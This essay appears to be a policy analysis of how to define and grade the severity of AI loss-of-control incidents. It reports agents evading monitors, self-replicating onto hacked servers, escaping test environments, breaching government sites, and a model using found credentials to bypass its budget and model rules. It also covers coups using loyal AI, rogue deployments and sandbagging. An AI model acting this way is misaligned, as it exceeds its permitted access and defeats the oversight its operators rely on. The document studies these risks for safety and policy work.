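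Rein thinks that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. But these records help only if the agent cannot tamper with them, so he wants companies to treat the systems that store them as critical security infrastructure. An agent that could alter its logs might hide how long it had been active.

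Estimating the number of missed cases is harder. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them, or about 170. This rate is useful for agents whose sessions were recorded, but a rogue deployment might leave no session to examine. It would then be missing from the sample that analysts would use to estimate how common such deployments are.

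A company could instead test its own detection. Suppose its staff plant ten harmless unauthorised jobs without telling the security team, which finds eight of them. If the team also finds four real ones, the company can estimate that there were five in total. This estimate holds only if real rogue agents are as easy to find as the planted jobs, and agents that try to hide presumably are not. Based on his exercise at Anthropic, Rein roughly estimated that a hostile model trying to achieve anything substantial would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take so many actions.

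That estimate is one expert's judgement about one company in early 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If that is right, such estimates become less reliable as the events they describe become more likely. It still makes sense to include undetected persistence in a threat model, and companies can test for it, but an incident register can record it only after someone discovers it.

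### Offences that need no damage

Criminal law punishes some unauthorised uses of computers before any damage occurs. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. The prosecution need not prove that the person caused damage or even gained access.

The maximum sentence for this basic offence is two years in prison. It rises to five if the person intended to commit a further serious offence, and to ten if they acted without authorisation and either intended to impair a computer or were reckless about impairing one. Causing serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security can bring 14 years, or life if the damage is to national security or involves death, illness or injury. These last two penalties also apply to someone who creates a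 significant risk of such damage.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Convention on Cybercrime gives two reasons for banning mere intrusion. The first is that organisations and individuals have an interest in controlling their own systems undisturbed, which makes the loss of control a harm in itself. The second is that an early prohibition helps to protect them from what intruders might do next, which makes the loss of control a hazard. There is therefore legal precedent for both positions.

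The same document records the objection that some intrusions create no danger, and that some have even exposed security weaknesses that the owners could then fix. A range of countries therefore require more than intrusion alone, and the convention lets them limit the offence to cases where, for instance, the intruder broke through security measures or had a dishonest purpose. Countries may also exclude petty misconduct.

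A severity scale for AI could borrow the structure of the British Act. Unauthorised operation would get a low rating from the day it began, and the rating could rise only if the operation became more robust or caused damage. This would record the idle system without rating it as severely as a pandemic.

The requirement of intent is harder to apply to AI agents. The British offence depends on what a person knew, and when an agent breaks into a computer, there may be no person who knew about it. Liu reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this difficulty at the Senate hearing. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That would remove the need to prove intent, but liability would again depend on damage having occurred.

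A civil claim can focus on the access itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident, seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access rather than money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". A severity scale can leave out intent because it isn't used to punish anyone. But criminal courts also use intent to exclude innocent accidents, so a scale that leaves it out needs another way to exclude them.

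### A forgotten job and an authorised agent

Suppose an engineer sets up an AI agent to tidy a test database every night, then leaves the company. Two years later the agent is still running and nobody remembers it. If an agent counts as a rogue deployment whenever no human knows it is running, this one qualifies, even though it is doing what the engineer asked and anyone who found it could easily switch it off. Redwood Research's definition covers similar cases, such as employees skipping safety steps out of laziness or incompetence.

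Requiring that nobody ever gave permission would exclude the forgotten tidy-up agent, but it would also make an approval last forever, however much an agent's work had changed since. Requiring only the lowest level of robustness would not exclude the tidy-up agent, which has survived casual notice for two years because nobody looked. An active investigation would distinguish it from an agent that evades control, because the tidy-up agent would do nothing to avoid being found. Until a deployment has shown that it can survive such an investigation, it seems best to record it as a hazard. The tidy-up agent may be a real hazard, for example if it still holds a password to the customer database.

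The opposite error is to miss harm done by agents that had permission to run, such as the two described earlier that destroyed production systems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) suggests these two cases are typical. The researchers rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause, and reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications. In most incidents with real-world harm, there was no attacker and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Agents built on five current models still made the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. An endpoint based on unauthorised operation would presumably record few of these incidents.

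That may not count against it, since many people would call such incidents accidents rather than losses of control. Redwood Research describes cases that are harder to dismiss. With every safety measure in place, an AI system might lead an agency to recommend a foolish war by slipping carefully chosen errors into intelligence analyses. Or it might sabotage safety research until its developers trusted models they shouldn't. Redwood thinks early versions of such systems would struggle to do this, because they would have to take many actions under observation. But if one succeeded, the result could be as bad as anything a rogue deployment might cause, even though the endpoint was never reached.

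Some agents have permission to run but take actions they weren't permitted to take. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation took unauthorised actions online, although the evaluators had started them deliberately. If permission to run covers everything an agent does during the run, none of those actions could count as unauthorised operation. If each action needs its own permission, every overreach in METR's catalogue counts, and the endpoint becomes any departure from instructions.

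A workable rule between these might be that an agent is operating without permission once it acts beyond the machines and accounts its operators specified. The British agents would count if they reached systems outside the test. The agent that wiped a database would not, because it was allowed to use that database. The rule depends on operators setting limits in advance, so an agent with open internet access and no stated limits would never count.

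## Can acquired resources measure severity?

An analyst could grade loss of control by the money, computing power, credentials or physical equipment that an AI system holds without authorisation. An agent that moves beyond the machines and accounts its operators specified usually gains something, and investigators can list what it gained. The idle system on its rented servers would score higher the more servers it rented. This grade would measure size, which a robustness grade does not, and it would not require a forecast of deaths.

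Money is an attractive unit because it buys most of the other resources. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that being able to acquire it is virtually the same as being able to acquire resources in general. Resources may also help an AI system more than a human thief. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent's capability grows with its computing power, so an agent that gains resources becomes better at gaining more.

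### Rogue replication

This idea comes from the rogue replication threat model, which METR introduced in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent obtains computing power and uses it to run copies of itself, which then do the same. People cannot contain these agents by intervening at a single point, because they have to disable every copy.

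RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the abilities this would take. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. A severity scale based on acquired resources would therefore start to rise before a system could do much with those resources.

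RepliBench simplifies each task and tests it separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers models up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as only "Speculative", because the two studies it considered, RepliBench and one other, gave conflicting evidence.

Air and colleagues tested the steps together by telling each agent to break into a server, extract login details and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a longer run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States,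 Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first prompt.

Each target had one easy vulnerability and no further defences, and the agents had been instructed to replicate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-defended targets or about whether agents would replicate unprompted. But it does show that a model can complete the whole sequence, which had been in doubt.

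Developers have given replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. METR's 2026 assessment focused on rogue deployments inside AI companies, where an agent could take computing power without buying it.

### From stolen money to agent copies

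Suppose an AI system steals $1 million and spends it all on renting accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. It runs Qwen3.5-122B, which used two Nvidia H100 accelerators in Air and colleagues' tests. If each H100 rents for $3 an hour, a pair costs $4,320 for a 30-day month, so the system could run 231 pairs for that month.

One loaded model can serve several agents at once, so the number of agents depends on how many can share a pair. The table shows results for one and ten agents per pair at a range of rents.

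| Rent for two H100s | Agents for a month, one per pair | Agents for a month, ten per pair |
|---|---|---|
| $5 an hour | 277 | 2,770 |
| $6 an hour | 231 | 2,310 |
| $8 an hour | 173 | 1,730 |

The same theft could therefore support 173 agents or 2,770. The period matters as much, because the money that would run 231 pairs for a month would run only 19 for a year. For comparison, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) notes that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem.

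To last longer than a month, the agents would have to cover their own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. In the example, the ten agents sharing each pair of accelerators would have to earn $4,320 a month, or $432 each, for the rent alone. The paper mentions an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At that rate, an agent could pay its own share of the rent but not the full rent on a pair, and thousands of agents doing the same would presumably earn less each.

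Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could earn a reliable income, partly because the best agent had completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer agents. A more capable agent might earn more, but if its weights are not public, it would have to steal them before running copies of itself on rented accelerators.

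A system can also hijack computers instead of paying for them. The 231 pairs in the example contain 462 accelerators. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that 15 to 20 million data-centre accelerators shipped over four years, so a system would need to hijack fewer than one in 30,000 of them. An analyst could value hijacked machines at their rental price, but the danger may not grow in proportion to the total.

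Crawley and Tanaka explain why with a simple model in which a population of agents grows by breaking into computers together and loses members when, for example, defenders shut them down. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost in the same period. The population grows if the chance of success is greater than μ/κ. Larger groups are more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows.

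In one of their illustrations, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to maintain their numbers. The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. With one agent per pair at $6 an hour, running 463 agents for a month would cost almost exactly $2 million. On these numbers, a population that started with $1.9 million would shrink and one that started with $2.1 million would grow, even though a resource scale would rate the two thefts almost equally.

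Crawley and Tanaka chose the numbers to show how a threshold works, but did not establish that any real population is near one. They also assumed in their model that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones and never run short of machines to take over.

### Resources and power

Resources matter because they give a system power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. This error could do a lot of harm, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something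 like hack into more computers or resist removal.

Carlsmith fears disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many competing ones. He compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered although no single human rules the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that there are many ways to resist his argument that this could happen, but a severity scale needs only the definitions.

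Under those definitions, the total of an AI system's resources seems inadequate as a measure of severity. Disempowerment depends on what people have left, and Carlsmith stresses that the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on the system's abilities. He describes an experiment in which AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to lock away ramps that they had no direct use for, so that their opponents couldn't use them. A list of the players' useful possessions would not have shown why they took the ramps. Carlsmith's suggested threshold for high-impact power-seeking is more than $1 trillion of damage, not a quantity of resources held.

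*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formally measures power as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals. The measure uses a map of every position the agent could reach and the moves between them. Each position has a random score between 0 and 1, and each set of scores represents one possible goal. For each goal, there is a best average score the agent could get in future from its current position. The power of that position is the average of these best scores over many goals.

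An agent that can never leave its position has a power of 1/2, the average of a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose between two positions and stay in either will pick the better one for each goal, which raises the average to 2/3. A choice among three positions gives 3/4, and a choice among 99 gives 0.99. The first few options add the most, so on this measure, escaping a sealed test environment could increase an agent's power more than gaining another million dollars.

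The measure depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to stay in a dead end, the dead end would count as the position with the most power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that in many environments positions with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer, for most ways of weighting the goals. A harder practical problem is that nobody can map every position and move available to an agent in the real economy.

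Both accounts treat power as an ability, which makes unauthorised resources mainly a hazard. The stolen $1 million has already harmed its owner, and a severity scale would record that as a financial loss. If we assume that the AI system will never use the money, there is no further harm to record. The same reasoning applies to hijacked computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that replicating agents might disrupt critical services by taking up too many resources, but the scale would also record that disruption as a consequence.

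### A six-cent breach

Credentials are the hardest resource to price. One administrator's password for a power grid could matter more than millions of dollars, but it has no obvious market value. A thief can also copy the password, so nothing appears to be missing.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a small real case. Claude Opus 5 was working on an AI research task with a fixed budget when it found credentials for its own model in its workspace. It wrote scripts to test whether requests made with these credentials reduced its balance, and found that the requests did not. The credentials let it bypass both its budget and a rule about which model it could use as a teacher. A monitoring agent reported this and the researchers stopped the run, but 15 requests had already succeeded. They were worth $0.06 at list prices, so the incident would fall near zero on a severity scale measured in dollars.

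An analyst could instead score a credential by the most damage its permissions allow. This is still a forecast, but it is easier than predicting what an AI system will do, because administrators can look up what an account can change. A high score does not necessarily mean that the agent would be hard to stop, however, because administrators can cancel a password within minutes of learning that it was taken.

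Wealth also doesn't make an agent hard to stop. Qu and colleagues observe that a self-funding agent tied to one host stops when someone shuts the host down, "irrespective of its balance". They treat replication as a further level of independence, which an agent reaches in practice when it can start new copies faster than people remove them. A wealthy agent on one server may therefore be easier to stop than an agent with no money running on a hundred hijacked machines.

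### Persuasion and willing handovers

An AI system that persuaded a minister to cancel safety inspections would have gained power without acquiring anything an auditor could find. Carlsmith lists this kind of social influence as a possible route to power, along with lobbying and support for particular politicians. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models were better at changing people's political attitudes in conversation, and that small models trained to persuade could rival much larger ones. It measured the change in percentage points against a control group. Investigators of a real incident would rarely have a control group, and even if they did, they could not convert percentage points of opinion into accelerator-hours.

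People may also give AI systems resources willingly. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. The Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data.

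A scale that counts only unauthorised holdings would give a score of zero to resources that people hand over, however large they became. Counting all holdings would be too broad, because it would include those of every trading program a bank runs. Fraud is harder to classify, since a victim who approves a payment has technically authorised it. A sensible rule would ignore permission that an AI system obtained by deception.

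Resources that people willingly hand over to an AI are harder to assess. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power, and he is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. But people may find that they cannot reverse a handover they chose freely. For authorised resources, whether the owner can take them back is therefore a more useful test than how much they are worth. For example, a firm with a billion dollars in its trading agent's account still controls the money if it can close the account the same day.

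## Whose control is lost?

Whether people have lost control of an AI system depends on which people we mean. For example, a firm that can close its trading agent's account controls the money in it, but the clients whose savings are there may not. Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control must specify who has it and over which of their goals. They consider control by individuals, by coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and by humanity as a whole.

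For AI incidents, it helps to split the middle group, because a company that trains a model can change it in ways that a company that rents access to it cannot. This gives five levels: the user who instructs the system, the organisation that deploys it, the developer that trained it, the state where it operates, and humanity. Anthropic makes a similar division among the first three when it describes whose instructions its model Claude should consider: end users, the operators who build products on Claude, and Anthropic itself.

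### One case for each rung

The user whose coding agent wiped a production database lost control on the lowest rung. The developer of the underlying model presumably kept control, since it could still retrain the model or withdraw it from service.

The organisation that deploys an AI can lose control of it, as Air Canada did in 2022 when its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted company policy. The airline could have taken the chatbot down at any moment, so it lost control only in Chin and colleagues' broad sense, in which control means reliably achieving one's goals.

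Recent reports describe more cases at the developer's level. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents repeatedly bypassed safeguards during testing, escaping restricted environments and using unauthorised methods to retrieve data. If OpenAI ran these tests itself, it was the user, deployer and developer, and no customer could have stepped in. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of at least four more incidents, in which agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to.

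The best real example of a state losing control is probably the Netherlands, which used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag high-risk applicants for welfare payments. The system discriminated against certain groups, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Officials could have switched the system off, so this too is a loss of control only under a broad definition. Under a stricter one, a state would lose control if it ordered an AI system on its territory to stop and could not enforce the order, which does not seem to have happened yet.

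A state can also be harmed by a system that it never controlled. YAC News reports that an OpenAI agent read nonpublic files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents accessed some American government website data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). Australia briefly lost exclusive control of its server, but it never controlled the agent. It seems best to record Australia as a victim and the loss of control on OpenAI's rung. Otherwise, any government that an AI agent hacked would count as having lost control of AI.

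The only cases in which humanity as a whole loses control are hypothetical. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes one in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose survival skills and control over infrastructure, or cannot collectively decide to shut the systems off. If they cannot decide together, humanity loses control even if every government can still switch off the systems in its own country. Each government might refuse to go first because its economy would collapse while its rivals' economies kept running.

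### Stolen and open weights

Control can also pass from one party to another, as when someone steals a model's weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted. His account is second-hand, but these experts are responsible for protecting the weights.

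Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a copy of a model. The developer still runs its own copy, but only the thief can monitor, update or shut down the stolen one. Chin and colleagues observe that one party's gain in control can reduce another's, as happens here. Running the stolen copy is misuse, and becomes a loss of control in the stricter sense only if the thief also loses control of the copy. That could easily happen, because a thief may remove the model's safeguards and lack the developer's monitoring tools.

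Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a different problem because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out a range of ways to release a model. A developer that lets customers use a model only through its own servers can still refuse a request or close an account. Meta's licence restricts how people may use its Llama models, and Meta can sue someone who breaks it, but Meta cannot switch off their copy.

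The developer of an open-weight model gives up continuing control of it on release, so the developer cannot lose that control in a later incident. Control passes to whoever runs each copy. When Air and colleagues' agent spread an open-weight Qwen model across four countries, Qwen's developer could not have recalled it, but the researchers running the experiment presumably could have stopped it.

Someone running a copy of a model can also give up control of it on purpose. For example, they could tell a downloaded model to keep itself running and ignore all further orders, and they would lose control of it if it were capable of obeying. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues note that loss of control could come from people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. The Safety Report suggests some motives, including malice, a belief that less human control would be better, and,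 for people who have become attached to AI, ethical objections to restricting it. Nobody knows how common these motives are.

### A leader with loyal AI systems

A coup ordinarily needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders, and it can be stopped if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and armies and ministries might later adopt those models. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents can.

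Suppose a president orders AI systems to arrest the legislature, and they obey but would stop if the president told them to. The usual tests of control are whether someone can direct, correct and stop an AI system, and the president passes them easily. But the legislature, the courts and the public have lost any say over the systems that now govern them. The company that built the systems may have lost its say too, unless its chief executive is leading the coup.

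Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says the most catastrophic outcomes include a global takeover by AI systems and an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic's own staff. A definition that requires a system to be outside everyone's control leaves out seizures of power by people. One reasonable defence of this is that a coup has human culprits whom other people may deter, bargain with or outlive, so it calls for different precautions. But a list of the worst things AI could do to human self-government would be incomplete if it used this definition.

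### Control inversion

The president's control might not last. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that more capable and autonomous AI systems will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it to their users. He thinks the first group to build superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. By his standard, people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

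Aguirre illustrates the difficulty with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of everyone else at a rapidly growing company. A year at the company feels like about a week to the executive, and a meeting that feels an hour long to the executive takes more than two days for everyone else. The staff cannot wait for approval of each decision, so they choose which few to bring and how to present them. The executive has no time to investigate the alternatives and approves nearly everything. The executive still holds the title and signs the documents, but the staff effectively decide what gets signed. AI systems could come to direct their operators in the same way without disobeying an order.

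Aguirre's argument applies even if the staff are loyal. He holds that differences between humans and AI in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless even if the AI were perfectly aligned. His earlier essay, Keep the Future Human, distinguishes losing control of AI from losing or ceding control to it. In the analogy, the slow executive has lost or ceded control to the staff.

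Chin and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison with a shepherd, who does not command each sheep and leaves much of the work to the dog, but still has meaningful control of the flock. On their definition, the slow executive would also be in control if the company reliably achieved the executive's goals. But the comparison only works if results are easier to check than to produce. The shepherd can see whether the sheep are in the pen, while the executive learns how the company is doing mostly from the staff. Aguirre himself allows that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible if developers use formally verified systems, which have mathematical proofs about their behaviour, and expand them slowly and with extreme care.

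Aguirre and Davidson's group could both be right about who would end up in charge, though they seem to disagree. If AI can replace an army and a civil service before it becomes too capable for anyone to control, a coup leader might rule for a while and then lose power to the same systems. The coup would make that easier, because the leader would have dismissed many of the people who could have noticed the systems misbehaving and stopped them.

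### "Anyone's control" and the developer's control

Whether these cases count as loss of control depends on whose control a definition mentions. The 2026 Safety Report counts only systems that are "outside of anyone's control". *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable models, lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. The table compares only these phrases and leaves out the Safety Report's condition about recovery and the law's threshold for damage.

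| Event | Outside of anyone's control? | Evading the control of its developer or user? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent defies its user and wipes a database | No, the user can stop it | Yes, the user's |
| An agent escapes a developer's test and staff stop it that evening | Perhaps, for a few hours | Yes, the developer's |
| A stolen model obeys the thief | No | Doubtful, since the thief took it |
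| An open-weight model obeys someone who downloaded it | No | No |
| Loyal systems carry out a coup for a president | No | Only if they also escape their developer's limits |
| Operators approve whatever their system proposes | Arguably | Probably not |
| An agent copies itself and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |

Under the first phrase, an event does not count as loss of control if even one person has working control of the AI, including a thief or a dictator. This keeps loss of control separate from misuse, but it also means that a model's classification stays the same when someone far more dangerous steals it.

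The Californian phrase names particular parties, so it can cover small incidents as well as large ones. The word "evading" suggests that the model itself must act, which would exclude a model that someone merely steals or downloads. A broader phrase such as "outside the control of its developer" would cover theft, but it would also cover every open-weight model from the day of release, including those used only for harmless tasks such as translation.

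Naming two parties in a definition creates another difficulty, because the two may want different things. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse orders to attack hospitals, and the model refuses such an order from a user. It has arguably evaded the user's control by remaining under the developer's, but few people would call this a dangerous loss of control. A definition that names more than one party therefore needs a rule about whose instructions take priority.

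### Is a higher rung always more severe?

There is a good argument that losing control at a higher rung is worse, because each rung can serve as a backup for the ones below. If a user loses control of an agent, the deploying company can close the account, and if the company fails, the developer can withdraw the model. A state can seize the developer's servers and ask other states for help. If humanity as a whole loses control, there is no one else to ask for help. Higher rungs also tend to include more people.

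A loss of control on a higher rung of the ladder can be less harmful than one on a lower rung. If a ministry's chatbot gives the wrong dates for the fishing season for a month because the contractor who maintained it has gone bankrupt, the loss is on the higher rung because the ministry belongs to a state. But it would obviously be worse if a developer lost control of a highly capable model that had copied itself abroad and could find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. A loss on a higher rung need not affect more people, either. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A failure at one of these companies could affect far more people than live in a small state.

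Chin and colleagues also ask which goals someone has lost control over, and the answer explains the result. In their *Titanic* example, some passengers reached America alive but late and without their luggage, while the captain lost his ship and his life. The ministry has lost control over a minor goal, and the developer may have lost its ability to avoid causing blackouts across a continent.

A defender of the ladder could reply that both incidents are on the wrong rung, and that an incident belongs on the rung of the highest party that has tried and failed to stop the system, or clearly could not. The fishing chatbot would then be on the deploying organisation's rung, because the ministry was only acting as one and the state could have unplugged the chatbot at any time. The escaped model would already be past the state's rung if no government can stop it. Both placements are right, but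 the rule would also rank the idle system on its rented servers above a hospital's dosing program that kills 40 patients before a nurse unplugs it. That ranking is wrong because the revised ladder, like a robustness grade, measures persistence rather than harm.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, if a system's abilities and actions stay the same, losing control on a higher rung is usually worse because fewer people remain who could intervene. Even this claim has exceptions when the person in control is a tyrant. If a dictator's AI systems stopped obeying, no one would control them, but the dictator's victims might be better or worse off, depending on what the systems did next.

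## How should the chance of recovery affect severity?

If losing control is worse when fewer people could get it back, a severity score should reflect the chance of recovery. But people use "recovery" to mean at least four things: stopping the system, regaining control of what it holds, repairing the damage, and restoring the choices people had before.

### Four kinds of recovery

Imagine that AI agents take over the computers that run a country's container ports, and the cranes stop. Engineers stop the agents by cutting power to the machines they run on. The port authority still lacks control of its property, because the agents changed the passwords on the crane software and moved money into accounts it cannot open. Once it regains control, it has to repair the damage by rebuilding the cargo records and clearing the queue of ships. Even when every crane is working again, the country may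 not have the choices it had before. If shipping lines have signed long contracts with ports abroad in the meantime, it can no longer choose to be the region's main hub.

Any of these can happen without the others. The user whose coding agent wiped a database could stop the agent at once, but could repair the damage only with a backup. If an agent publishes a company's trade secrets, engineers can shut it down and recover every server, but the company can never again choose to keep them secret. Nobody can stop the idle system on its rented servers, but there is nothing to repair. A hospital whose clinicians have forgotten how to read scans unaided could switch off its AI at any time, but it would have no good alternative.

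Definitions of loss of control that set a condition about recovery consider only whether people can regain control.

### Harm per day

A simple formula for severity multiplies the harm per day by the number of days until people regain control, then adds any permanent harm. If a port shutdown costs $500 million a day and lasts four days, the first part is $2 billion. If $300 million of food also rots on the docks, the total is $2.3 billion.

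In a milder event, agents settle in a country's data centres, steal $200,000 worth of computing a day, and do nothing else, but nobody can ever remove them. The formula gives an infinite total because the theft never ends. Any permanent nuisance would therefore count as more severe than any disaster that ends, which is absurd.

An analyst can avoid this by counting only a fixed number of years or by discounting, which means treating a harm as slightly smaller for each year before it happens. With discounting, the total for a harm that continues forever is the yearly harm, here $73 million, divided by the discount rate.

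| How the analyst counts the future | Port shutdown | Permanent theft |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 years only | $2.3 billion | $0.73 billion |
| First 30 years only | $2.3 billion | $2.19 billion |
| First 100 years only | $2.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Forever, discounted at 4% a year | $2.3 billion | $1.83 billion |
| Forever, discounted at 3% a year | $2.3 billion | $2.43 billion |

Without discounting, the theft overtakes the shutdown after about 31.5 years. The ranking also depends on the discount rate, and changes at about 3.2%. An analyst can't determine which row to use by investigating the agents, so two people who agree on every fact may still rank the events differently. They should at least state the period or discount rate they chose.

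The formula also assumes that daily harm stays constant. If the theft grew by 10% a year, it would overtake the port shutdown in its fifteenth year, even without discounting. A small permanent event is therefore much more worrying if the system is still acquiring resources.

The port figure also has a problem, because the formula includes losses only until control returns. Suppose the authority regains control on the fourth day, but the ports work at half capacity for another six days while staff rebuild the records. The formula leaves out the $1.5 billion lost over those six days. For damage of this kind, it makes more sense to count losses until the repairs are finished.

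### Option value

Lost choices are the part of the harm that is hardest to value. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s when they considered whether to develop wilderness. If developers flood a valley for a dam, people cannot get it back if they later learn that it was valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving the valley has extra value because people can still decide either way once they know more. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

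For example, a government might be deciding whether to give an AI system permanent control of the power grid. The system is equally likely to save or lose $400 million over its lifetime, and a short period of operation will show which. The possible gain and loss cancel out, so the expected damage is zero.

If the government could remove the system after that period, it would keep a good system and remove a bad one. If we ignore any losses during the trial, the government would have an even chance of gaining $400 million or nothing, worth $200 million on average. Making the handover irreversible therefore costs $200 million, even though the expected damage is zero. This holds even if the government is indifferent to risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

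The value of the off switch depends on learning, which the OECD lists as a necessary element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the trial revealed nothing, the government would have no reason to use the switch, and losing it would cost nothing. If the trial exposed only half of the bad systems, the switch would be worth $100 million. A severity scale based on this value would therefore assign little harm when a company that never checks its AI systems becomes unable to stop them, because the company would not have known when to stop them anyway. The scale could avoid rewarding such carelessness by valuing the switch as if the company had competent monitoring.

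Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the valley. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption would hold for the power grid if a neighbouring country were already running the same system, because the government could wait and watch. But if the government can learn about the system only by running it, it would learn nothing by waiting. It would need a trial that it could end. For AI, option value is therefore a stronger reason to keep a working off switch than to delay.

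Counting lost option value would give the idle system a severity score. The ability to shut the system down is worth the damage that people could have prevented by switching it off once they learned it was dangerous. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case because it removes nearly every choice people might later have wanted to make. These values still come from forecasts of consequences, so if the idle system later does damage, analysts should remove its lost option value from the register, just as they would remove expected deaths.

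### Reversible and irreversible threats at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible from irreversible threats in its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. That section covers models that use their access to an organisation's systems to tamper with its work or decisions. It considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of future models, self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights to outside computers), and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company.

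Anthropic claims separately for reversible and irreversible threats that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". Both claims cover only threats from Anthropic's internal use of its models, and only misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. The claim about reversible threats also excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which models quietly hold back effort across much safety research, because Anthropic covers that in a separate claim.

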